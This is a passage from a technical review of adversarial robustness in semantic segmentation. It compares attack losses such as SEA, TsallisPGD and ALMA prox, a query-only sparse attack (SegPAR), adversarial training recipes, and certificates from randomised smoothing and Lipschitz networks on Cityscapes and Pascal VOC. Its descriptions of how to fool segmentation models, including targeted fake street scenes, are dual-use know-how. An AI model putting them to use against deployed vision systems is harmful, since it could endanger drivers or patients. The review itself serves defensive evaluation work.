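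| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| 1/255 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

With perturbations of up to 1/255, pixel accuracy fell to 17.2% under CosPGD, 12.9% under SegPGD and 4.9% under SEA. SEA ran three times as many iterations as the other two attacks, but the extra iterations explain little of its lead. Masked cross-entropy, one of the losses SEA uses, reduced accuracy to 5.9% and mIoU to 1.6 on its own, with the same 300 iterations as CosPGD and SegPGD.

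### Ten attacks on every image

SEA's three losses all aim to do the most damage within a perturbation budget. An earlier paper, *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022), instead looks for the smallest perturbation that mislabels at least 99% of the pixels. Its attack, ALMA prox, gives every pixel its own penalty for staying correct. The penalty grows while the pixel is still labelled correctly and shrinks once it is mislabelled, and the attack gradually stops trying to change the 1% that are hardest to mislabel. In each iteration, a separate calculation reduces the largest colour changes, since these alone determine the ℓ∞ norm. The attack is slow, taking about 24 hours to run 500 iterations on each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images with the largest model.

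Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) combined both approaches in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. Their ten attacks are ALMA prox, DAG with two step sizes, another minimum-perturbation attack called PDPGD, four attacks that use losses from an earlier version of SEA, and two attacks of their own. Both new attacks use Adam, an optimiser common in training, to choose the size of each step. One raises cross-entropy, while the other lowers the cosine similarity between the model's raw scores and the correct labels. When a minimum-perturbation attack produces a perturbation larger than the budget of 8/255, they cut it back to fit.

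They ran all ten attacks on every image and kept the worst result. Using a variety of attacks mattered more than improving any one of them, because different models were weak against different attacks and none of the ten was always best. On an ordinary DeepLabv3 trained on Cityscapes, the mIoU averaged image by image ranged from 0.00 to 5.48 depending on the attack. Even the weakest attack made this model collapse, but the attacks differed far more on models with some defence.

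### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues returned to the weights of the pixels. They replaced cross-entropy with the Tsallis loss

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

whose gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q). The number q sets which pixels count. As q approaches 1 the multiplier approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q = −1 the multiplier is p². The correct pixel with p = 0.9 then has a weight of 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the wrong one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.0001 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The published formulas give these weights for the same two pixels under the other losses:

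| Loss | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last iteration | 0.050 | 0.495 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.081 | 0.0001 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, since PGD uses just the sign of the summed gradient.

Matyasko and colleagues calculate that a pixel's influence peaks near p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.67 for q = −1 and 0.5 for q = 0. No fixed value of q was best across datasets, models and budgets, so TsallisPGD moves q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It focuses first on pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently, then on less certain ones, and by the end its loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers chose this schedule from six candidates using separate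 validation images, then left it unchanged.

Across 21 combinations of model and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank among six attacks. Its advantage was clearest on models with adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training set. On ordinary models, masked cross-entropy did about as well.

Matyasko and colleagues ran all six losses with 300 iterations, automatic step sizes and SEA's shrinking budget. Under these equal conditions, CosPGD did better on average than SegPGD, the reverse of their order for UPerNet in the table. Some of the reported differences between attacks may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the loss.

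### What is left of ordinarily trained models

On Cityscapes, Matyasko and colleagues' ordinary PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 68.6. TsallisPGD reduced it to 5.6 at 0.25/255, 0.1 at 0.5/255 and 0.0 at 1/255. Even plain cross-entropy, with the same improved search, reduced it to 1.0 at 1/255. The choice of loss mattered more on Pascal VOC, where at 1/255 cross-entropy reduced mIoU from 85.9 to 7.3 and TsallisPGD reduced it to 0.1.

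Halmosi and colleagues used their ten attacks at 8/255 on six normally trained models: PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both datasets, and UPerNet with two sizes of ConvNeXt on Pascal VOC. All six scored 0.00 on pixel accuracy, pooled mIoU and mIoU averaged image by image. They concluded that the choice between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 made no significant difference.

This leaves no basis for choosing among such models at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. In the 2018 table, an engineer could still compare scores of 20.9 and 7.8 at ε = 8. When both scores are 0.00, the engineer can conclude only that both models fail. The 2018 difference did measure how long each model withstood a short attack, but a patient attacker would run more than ten iterations.

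The earlier Pascal VOC and Cityscapes rankings also depended on the strength of the attack. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Pascal VOC, DeepLabv3 beat PSPNet under FGSM (37.6 against 36.8) but lost to it under 100 iterations of PGD (2.9 against 3.4). On Cityscapes, PSPNet led under FGSM (43.8 against 42.8) but trailed under PGD (0.3 against 0.4). These gaps are too small and inconsistent to justify preferring either model.

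Rony and colleagues used ALMA prox to attack DeepLabV3+, a descendant of DeepLab v2, and found a successful perturbation of less than 0.55/255 for every Cityscapes image they tried. These perturbations reduced the model's mIoU to 2.1%. They say that this contradicts the 2018 study by Arnab and colleagues, where models still had an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255. The two results aren't directly comparable, because DeepLabV3+ was not among the eight architectures in the 2018 study. Arnab and colleagues had also halved the width and height of the street scenes, and a small perturbation does more damage on a larger image.

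PSPNet, usually the most robust model on Cityscapes in 2018, is also the model that Matyasko and colleagues reduced to zero at 1/255, although theirs had a ResNet-50 backbone instead of ResNet-101. The multiscale DeepLab v2 that Arnab and colleagues recommended does not appear in the newer comparisons described here. Its advantage over single-scale processing may remain, but it would have to hold against an attack that follows the gradient through all three scales and ignores pixels that are already misclassified.

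### Whether the order at tiny budgets is useful

A defender of robustness rankings could reply that 8/255 is too harsh a test. If every model scores zero, the models should be compared under a weaker attack, and they still differ at a quarter or half of a colour level.

Some of these differences are consistent across attacks. On Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues compared DeepLabV3+, using a ResNet-50 backbone, against a simple decoder on HRNetV2, a CNN that keeps a high-resolution copy of its features throughout. They ran 11 attack variants, each with and without a chosen target, and the HRNetV2 model took a larger median perturbation to defeat in all 22 cases. With ALMA prox and no target, the median was 0.51 colour levels for the HRNetV2 model and 0.32 for DeepLabV3+.

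UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T also seems harder to attack than PSPNet with ResNet-50. The Pascal VOC experiments by Croce and colleagues and by Matyasko and colleagues used the same search with two of the losses, Jensen–Shannon and masked cross-entropy. At 0.25/255, these attacks reduced UPerNet's scores to 41.9 and 39.6 and PSPNet's to 16.1 and 13.1, even though PSPNet had the better clean score. UPerNet also led at 0.5/255 and 1/255. The two models differ in backbone, decoder and training, so the result is better evidence for choosing this trained UPerNet over this trained PSPNet than for a claim about architecture.

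Other rankings reverse under stronger attacks. Rony and colleagues also compared DeepLabV3+ with SegFormer, a transformer, on Cityscapes, where their clean scores were 80.1 and 81.8. The table gives the median perturbation, in colour levels, that each attack needed to succeed on 99% of the pixels, so a larger number means a more robust model.

| Attack | Goal | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
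| DAG, larger step | any wrong labels | 6.30 | 8.83 |
| FMN | any wrong labels | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| ALMA prox | any wrong labels | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DAG, larger step | a chosen street scene | 11.34 | 9.82 |
| DAG, smaller step | a chosen street scene | 10.96 | 11.53 |
| ALMA prox | a chosen street scene | 1.15 | 0.65 |

FMN is a minimum-perturbation attack adapted from classification. Changing the attack or DAG's step size reverses the ranking of SegFormer and DeepLabV3+. Even under ALMA prox, the strongest attack, the ranking depends on the attacker's goal. SegFormer is more robust if the attacker wants any wrong labels, but DeepLabV3+ is more robust if the attacker wants the model to output a particular, plausible street scene. The second goal is arguably more dangerous for a car, because a plausible scene is harder for other software to reject than a scrambled one.

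The small budgets also don't correspond to a practical attacker. Changes below 1/255 usually vanish when software saves the image, and at 1/255 the PSPNet and UPerNet models already score close to zero. Rony and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack, whose perturbations are not valid 8-bit images. The size of the smallest harmful perturbation may still be a useful measure of how close a model's decisions are to changing, but an engineer would need separate evidence that the difference between 0.32 and 0.51 colour levels matters on the road.

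Measuring perturbations by their ℓ2 size doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. Under an ℓ2 attack tested by Gu and colleagues, PSPNet scored slightly higher than DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC (15.3 against 14.8) and slightly lower on Cityscapes (12.4 against 13.9). That attack was an older iterative method from image classification. The newer attacks, SEA and TsallisPGD, were published with tests on ℓ∞ budgets, so ℓ2 scores like these may still somewhat overstate robustness.

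### Attacks without gradients

Every attack so far follows gradients, which makes it vulnerable to gradient masking. In image classification, the standard test suite AutoAttack guards against this by including a black-box attack, but SEA does not include one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that hide their gradients, and they describe developing an efficient black-box attack on segmentation as a separate research problem. The omission matters for models that appear robust, but not for the ordinary models above, because gradient-based attacks have already found images that make them fail.

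*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack. It is decision-based, so the attacker sees only the final label of each pixel, without probabilities or gradients. It is also sparse, changing only a few per cent of the pixels, but it can set their colour values to 0 or 255. Song and colleagues compare such changes to dead camera pixels and stickers on road signs, so the results concern a different threat from faint noise spread over the whole image.

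The attack first runs the model on the clean image and divides the image into regions by predicted class. For each region, a small learning program picks pixels to change and submits the altered image to the model. The program gains reward for each pixel in the region whose label now differs from the original prediction, and loses reward for each one that has returned to its original label. An earlier method, RFPAR, rewarded any change of label, including a pixel's return to its original class. Working class by class keeps the search from using all its attempts on one large, easy region.

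Song and colleagues allowed roughly 1,000 queries per image and adapted three older attacks for comparison. These are the Cityscapes results, in mIoU out of 100:

| Model | Clean | PointWise | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 79.8 | 43.3 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 10.1 |
| PSPNet | 79.3 | 39.1 | 24.6 | 15.3 | 5.7 |
| SegFormer | 80.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 |
| SETR | 78.0 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 48.1 |

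The two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, kept more of their accuracy than the two CNNs, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, under every attack. The same was true on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. PointWise did less damage to the transformers even though it changed about twice as many pixels on them as on the CNNs. Within each pair, however, the order depended on the attack. PSPNet beat DeepLabv3 only under SparseEvo, while SegFormer led SETR under RFPAR and trailed it by 14 points under SegPAR.

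The gap between the families is the clearest difference between architectures in these experiments, but it was measured with the weakest attacks. A thousand queries is a small search over an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels, and SegPAR has already lowered SegFormer's score to 34.1, from 56.6 under RFPAR. When Rony and colleagues attacked SegFormer with full access to its gradients, its lead over DeepLabV3+ was less than a tenth of a colour level, and that lead disappeared when they changed the target.

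## Training against architecture, and proofs of robustness

The models that stronger attacks reduced to zero had all gone through ordinary training. Adversarial training, which attacks the model while it learns, makes models much more robust. UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone keeps an mIoU of 0.6% under attacks of size 1/255 after ordinary training, and about 65% at 4/255 after the best adversarial training. No difference between architectures in the earlier comparisons is nearly as large, so any ranking of architectures has to account first for how each model was trained.

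### The objective and its cost

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over training images x with their correct labels y. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so a few steps of PGD approximate it. The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to start again each time.

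An attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Croce and colleagues note that training with k attack steps therefore takes k + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training, so fifty epochs (passes through the training images) with five attack steps take as much as 300 ordinary epochs. Segmentation also seems to need more of this training than classification does. Fifty epochs with two attack steps are enough to produce a robust classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the same training produced no robustness in a segmentation model.

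### Starting from a robust backbone

The ordinary backbone is a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues replaced it with an adversarially trained one, then trained the whole segmentation model adversarially at a budget of 4/255. Every row in this table uses UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, the Pascal VOC dataset and the SEA attack. The last column is the number of attack steps plus one, multiplied by the number of epochs.

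| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean mIoU | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 | Cost in ordinary epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 150 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 150 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 900 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 300 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 300 |
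| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 88.6 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 1,800 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, changing only the starting weights, from an ordinary backbone to a robust one, raises pixel accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 86.7%. Training from an ordinary backbone for 300 epochs reaches 86.5%, so the main benefit of the robust start is that it takes a sixth of the time. This saving doesn't count the training needed to make the backbone robust, which earlier projects had already done before publishing their weights.

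The pattern is the same on ADE20K, which has 151 classes including the background, but accuracy is lower. With two attack steps and 128 epochs of training, pixel accuracy at 4/255 was 0.4% when training started from an ordinary backbone and 45.9% when it started from a robust one. Robustness reduced clean accuracy more here. The model that gained no useful robustness from adversarial training had a clean mIoU of 36.4, compared with 31.7 for the five-step model that started from a robust backbone.

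Ordinary pre-training, whether supervised or self-supervised, offers no comparable advantage. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares Pascal VOC segmentation models built on eight kinds of pre-training, seven of them self-supervised (learned from unlabeled images). The ALMA attack left all eight with an mIoU of 0.4 or less. The models' ranking varied between weaker attacks. Supervised pre-training had the highest mIoU under FGSM (38.3) but the lowest under PGD (10.9).

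### Mixing clean and attacked images

Two earlier methods trained on batches in which half the images were clean. Xu, Zhao and Jia published the first, DDC-AT, in 2021, and Gu and colleagues followed with a version that used SegPGD. Both seemed to combine some robustness with nearly normal accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues doubted this, because adversarially trained classifiers normally pay for robustness with clean accuracy. They ran their ten attacks at 8/255 on 22 adversarially trained models, including new ones for which they used only attacked images. These are the Cityscapes results, in mIoU:

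| Training | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, attacked | DeepLabv3, clean | DeepLabv3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3 | 0.00 | 67.0 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT, half attacked | 63.9 | 0.01 | 64.0 | 0.04 |
| PGD, half attacked | 61.9 | 0.04 | 63.3 | 0.01 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 59.7 | 0.01 | 59.9 | 0.00 |
| PGD, all attacked | 32.7 | 16.4 | 34.8 | 15.7 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 31.2 | 20.3 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

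Models given half-clean training resisted perturbations up to roughly half a colour level, against a quarter for ordinary models, which left them about as fragile in practice. Gu and colleagues had reported that their PSPNet kept an mIoU of 17.0 on Pascal VOC after 100 iterations of SegPGD at 8/255. The weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained a PSPNet with the published code, and their ten attacks reduced its mIoU to 0.02. Croce and colleagues reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT model to 0.1 at only 2/255.

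Training only on attacked images produced some robustness but halved the clean score, which few carmakers would accept. The UPerNet models were also trained only on attacked images, but their clean score on Pascal VOC fell by just a point or two. They had a robust backbone, a newer design and smaller training perturbations (4/255 instead of 8/255), so it is hard to attribute the difference to any one of these.

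### Architectures under similar training

The Cityscapes table allows a fairly well-controlled comparison of architectures, because PSPNet and DeepLabv3 share a ResNet-50 backbone and a training recipe. When both are trained only on attacked images, they differ by less than one point. Replacing PGD with SegPGD during training adds four or five points, and removing the clean images from training adds 16 to 21.

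Croce and colleagues compared designs that are further apart. They trained PSPNet with ResNet-50 and UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T the same way on Pascal VOC, using a robust initialisation, five attack steps and 50 epochs. The newer UPerNet model scored much higher at both perturbation budgets, with an mIoU of 64.9 against PSPNet's 47.7 at 4/255, and 34.6 against 11.2 at 8/255.

It's less clear that the architecture caused UPerNet's lead over PSPNet. The models also had different decoders, optimisers and learning rates, and their backbones weren't equally robust before segmentation training. As ImageNet classifiers attacked at 4/255, ConvNeXt-T was right on 49.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 35.0%. Croce and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer ConvNeXt, since the two backbones are about the same size. But the weights came from projects published three years apart, and adversarial training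 recipes had changed in the meantime. An engineer can reasonably prefer the trained UPerNet to the trained PSPNet, but it's uncertain how much of its lead would remain if both backbones had been trained with the same recipe.

On ADE20K, whether UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T or Segmenter with ViT-S, a vision transformer, performs better depends on the perturbation budget. Both models were trained from a robust initialization for 128 epochs, with five attack steps.

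| Budget | UPerNet, accuracy | Segmenter, accuracy | UPerNet, mIoU | Segmenter, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.5 | 69.1 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 17.2 | 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The crossing is probably not an accident of one training run, because it recurred when Croce and colleagues trained the pair in two other ways, with an ordinary backbone for 128 epochs and with a robust one for 32. In both cases UPerNet had the higher accuracy at 4/255, the budget used in training, and Segmenter had it at 8/255. It is unclear whether the transformer explains this, since the models also differ in other ways. Segmenter has 26 million parameters and UPerNet 60 million, their optimisers differ, and Segmenter's ViT-S backbone began with less robustness as a classifier (44.4%). An mIoU of about 5 would also be useless in practice,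 so both models have failed at 8/255, where their order reverses.

Size alone made little difference within the ConvNeXt family. On Pascal VOC at 8/255, replacing ConvNeXt-T with the larger ConvNeXt-S raised mIoU from 34.6 to 36.4 and lowered pixel accuracy from 71.7 to 71.0.

### Two averages, and the objects that disappear

The UPerNet models are the most robust in these experiments, and Halmosi and colleagues confirmed their scores by attacking them again. The ten attacks reduced the ConvNeXt-T version's pixel accuracy from 92.8 to 71.8, close to what Croce and colleagues had found with SEA. Averaging IoU in a different way made the damage look far worse.

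Suppose a dataset has N images and C classes, and TP, FP and FN are the counts for class c in image n. The usual mIoU pools the counts over all the images:

mIoU by class = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σₙ TP / Σₙ (TP + FP + FN) ]

The alternative divides within each image first, then averages over images and classes:

mIoU by image = (1/NC) Σₙ Σ_c [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) ]

A bird might fill 100,000 pixels in one photograph and 1,000 in another. If an attack deletes the small bird from the segmentation and leaves the large one intact, the IoU for birds is 0.99 when the pixel counts are pooled, but 0.5 when it is averaged over the two images.

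Under attack, the ConvNeXt-T model's score fell from 72.09 to 32.79 when averaged by class, and from 74.07 to 13.20 when averaged by image. The ConvNeXt-S model did no better by image, falling from 75.11 to 12.89. Halmosi and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the image average to a size bias, in which training made the models more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example pictures, the attacks erase small birds completely, while much of a large bird survives.

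Background pixels also inflate the models' accuracy under attack. They make up 74% of the Pascal VOC validation set, and when Halmosi and colleagues left them out, the ConvNeXt-T model's accuracy under attack fell from 71.8% to 53.0%, and that of a PSPNet trained entirely on PGD images fell from 39.3% to 8.2%. The PSPNet had mostly learned to classify background pixels correctly under attack.

Lost objects may not explain the whole drop. One of the ten attacks, PDPGD, barely changed the ConvNeXt-T model's pixel accuracy, from 92.75 to 92.37, yet reduced the average by image from 74.07 to 20.02. So few extra wrong pixels could hardly have erased most of the small objects. Stray specks of wrong classes are a likelier cause. If an image contains a bird and background, each with an IoU of 0.9, the average is 0.9. If the model then adds five specks, each of a different class that isn't in the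 picture, those classes each have an IoU of zero, and the average over seven classes is 0.26. The average by image therefore falls both when a model misses objects, which is dangerous, and when it adds stray specks, which simple clean-up software might remove.

In both driving and medical imaging, a model could lead a robustness ranking by mIoU while missing the small objects that its users most need it to find. A pedestrian far down the road covers few pixels, so a pooled score depends mainly on pedestrians close to the camera, even though the car still has time to brake for the distant one. In a scan, a small lesion contributes almost nothing to a total dominated by large tumours, although missing it may be the more serious error.

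That remains an extrapolation from everyday photographs, since neither group tested the UPerNet models on street scenes or scans. The PSPNet trained on SegPGD images did not show the same gap on Cityscapes, where it scored 20.3 by class and 22.7 by image. An engineer could check directly by measuring how many pedestrians or lesions of each size a model still finds under attack.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

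Recent work has mostly looked for better attacks to use during training. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes EroSeg, which attacks pixels with uncertain labels first and then spreads to confident ones. The paper compares it with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on regions and object boundaries. A DeepLabv3 trained on Pascal VOC with seven-step EroSeg had an mIoU of 71.5 on clean images and 26.6 after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. PGD training gave 65.8 and 25.1, so EroSeg's advantage was mainly in clean accuracy.

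These robustness scores are probably too high. The EroSeg model scored 39.9 after ten attack steps and lost another 13 points in the next ten, so the attack had not yet reached its full effect. An ordinary DeepLabv3 still scored 5.5 after the same 20 steps, whereas Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks reduced such models to 0.00. EroSeg's training objective also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. This resembles training with half-clean batches, which produced models that failed under stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove that these models would fail too.

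In the same experiments, the model that scored higher before adversarial training scored lower after it, which matters to anyone who plans to pick the most robust ready-made model and then adversarially train it. After ordinary training, PSPNet scored slightly higher than DeepLabv3 under 20 steps of PGD on both Pascal VOC (6.2 against 5.5) and Cityscapes (2.8 against 1.5). After adversarial training, DeepLabv3 scored higher on both datasets with all ten recipes. With EroSeg and seven steps, it led by 26.6 to 21.9 on Pascal VOC and by 25.4 to 21.4 on Cityscapes. However, the attack is weak and the differences are modest.

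Another approach needs less compute because it alters the training images without computing attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes training on street scenes whose segments are given the style of other pictures. This greatly improved the robustness of DeepLabV3+ to untargeted FGSM. SegFormer was already more robust. After training on restyled images, it fell to about 80% of its clean accuracy under attack and then hardly changed as the perturbation grew. Such a plateau often means that a weak attack such as FGSM has stopped working. Under a targeted attack, the most robust SegFormer kept about 70% of its clean accuracy.

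Few users have the resources to retrain very large models. *Robust SAM* (2025) addresses this problem for the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object a user indicates. Full adversarial training of such a model takes a lot of computation and can erase some of what it has learned, so the method adjusts only 512 singular values, which are scaling factors inside the model's weight matrices. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers models with a frozen image encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the model is trained. Adversarial training of the encoder would mean retraining the entire system, so this defence instead reduces the image to a few colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Much of the apparent benefit may vanish once the attacker allows for the rounding, as with JPEG compression in the 2018 experiments.

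Adversarial training does not stop every new attack. According to *FSPGD* (2025), perturbations computed on one model can fool another that has had standard adversarial training. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* gathers published results on robust training and concludes that it works only "to some extent".

### Certificates from random noise

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness. A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the prediction. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) produced the first such certificates for large segmentation models on realistic images.

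Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and gives every pixel the class predicted most often across the copies. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a typical σ of 0.25 is about 64 colour steps, far more than any adversarial budget discussed so far.

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that a class with a large majority can't lose it. The exact guarantee is

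R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where τ is the share of the vote that a class has to exceed, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.75), for instance, is 0.67, because 75% of a normal distribution lies below 0.67 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius R is 0.17. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size up to 0.17 can then change the label of a pixel whose winning class has more than 75% of the vote.

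In segmentation, a single unstable pixel could prevent certification of the whole image. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by letting the model abstain on any pixel where no class's probability exceeds a threshold τ, so the guarantee covers only the remaining pixels. Abstentions cluster at the boundaries between classes, which is a problem for small objects because much of their area lies near an edge.

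The software can only estimate the true vote shares, because it can try only a finite number of copies. It uses ten copies to estimate each pixel's winning class, then counts votes in a fresh set of 100 or more. A statistical test then measures how likely the count would be if the true share were no more than τ. Errors add up across the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image, so if each test had a 0.001 probability of failing, there could be around 2,100 false certificates.

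The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of pixels. To keep the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.001, each pixel's test would need a p-value of at most 0.001 / 2.1 million, or about 5 in 10 billion. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which sorts the pixels by strength of evidence. The pixel with the strongest evidence has to meet Bonferroni's limit, the next has to meet 0.001 divided by one pixel fewer, which is slightly looser, and so on until a pixel fails. This gives the same protection with fewer abstentions.

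The correction also determines how many copies are needed. If the true share is 0.75, the probability that all 100 copies agree is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, which passes easily. For τ = 0.95, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so even a unanimous vote fails. Five hundred copies are enough, and Fischer and colleagues used that number for the higher threshold.

The certified results cover one architecture, HRNetV2, which was trained on noisy images and certified on 100 Cityscapes images. The first row of the table shows an ordinary model without a certificate. In the other rows, accuracy counts only pixels that are both correctly labeled and certified.

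| Image scale | σ | τ | Radius R | Accuracy | mIoU | Pixels abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary model | – | – | – | 97% | 81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59 | 11% | 93 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 6 | 40% | 92 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 54 | 10% | 76 |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 38 | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image before segmentation averages away some of the noise, which explains the jump from 34% to 86% at the same radius. At a radius of 0.17, combining several scales did no better than using the full-size image alone, although multiscale processing had looked promising in 2018. The combination gave an accuracy of 88% and an mIoU of 57, and took 1,040 seconds per image.

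### Certificates from the design of the network

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, build the guarantee into the architecture. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. They constrained every layer of a DeepLabV3-like network so that the network as a whole has a known L. If the best class at a pixel leads the second-best by a margin m, changing that pixel's label takes a perturbation of at least

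r = m / (√2 · L)

The attacker has one ℓ2 budget for all the pixels, and the squared r values add up. If every pixel had r = 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change at most 100 pixels, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1². In general, the software sorts the correctly labelled pixels from smallest r to largest and counts how many the budget could cover. This takes one run of the network, and the result is certain, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

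Massena and colleagues compared the two methods on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels:

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing, 60 runs | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing, 80 runs | 83.1% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, 60 runs | 38.9% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, 120 runs | 84.8% | 63.3 |

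Smoothing still gives the better certificate if each image can take a minute. With only 60 runs, even a unanimous vote can't establish a high vote share, so smoothing has to use a lower threshold and add more noise to certify the same radius, which reduces accuracy. A car needs an answer in a fraction of a second, so only the Lipschitz network is practical there.

The guarantee was much weaker on pictures of polyps, growths that doctors look for with a camera inside the bowel. The network is certified to miss no more than 61% of polyp pixels at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and no more than 87% at 0.3. Actual attacks may do less damage, because the proof allows for combinations of output changes that no real image could cause. On photographs of pets, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under three strong attacks widened as the budget grew.

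*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) build on randomised smoothing. Massena and colleagues concede that Lipschitz networks struggle to match smoothed models that use either many runs or a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) covers work based on conformal inference, a statistical method that sets error bounds from a sample of test cases. Exact verification by logical or numerical solvers remains limited to small networks. The field's best-known competition has included only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

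### Certified radii and the usual budgets

The certified perturbations are much smaller than those typical of the attack literature. Moving every value in a full Cityscapes image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √6,291,456, or about 79. The certified radius of 0.17 is more than 450 times smaller, and the radius of 0.82 is about 96 times smaller. A perturbation of size 0.17 spread evenly over the image would move each value by less than a fiftieth of a colour step. If concentrated, it could move a single value by 43 steps, or about 1,850 of the 6.3 million values by one step each.

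An ℓ2 certificate can therefore guarantee almost nothing at the ℓ∞ budgets in the tables above. *GSmooth* (2022) notes from earlier analyses that randomised smoothing works poorly for ℓ∞ budgets when inputs have many dimensions, so changing the type of noise won't easily solve the problem. No proof guarantees the mIoU of about 65 that the UPerNet models kept at 4/255. The only evidence for it is that several strong attacks failed to lower it much.

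Fischer and colleagues and Massena and colleagues each certified only one basic design for images, so neither group used certificates to rank segmentation architectures. Randomised smoothing could support a ranking, because it works with any model that outputs labels, but the ranking would largely reflect how well each model handles heavy random noise after training on it. Lipschitz certificates apply to fewer models. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Massena and colleagues had to exclude transformers, and their method can't show whether a transformer or a CNN is safer.

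## Large surveys of models under attack, noise and bad weather

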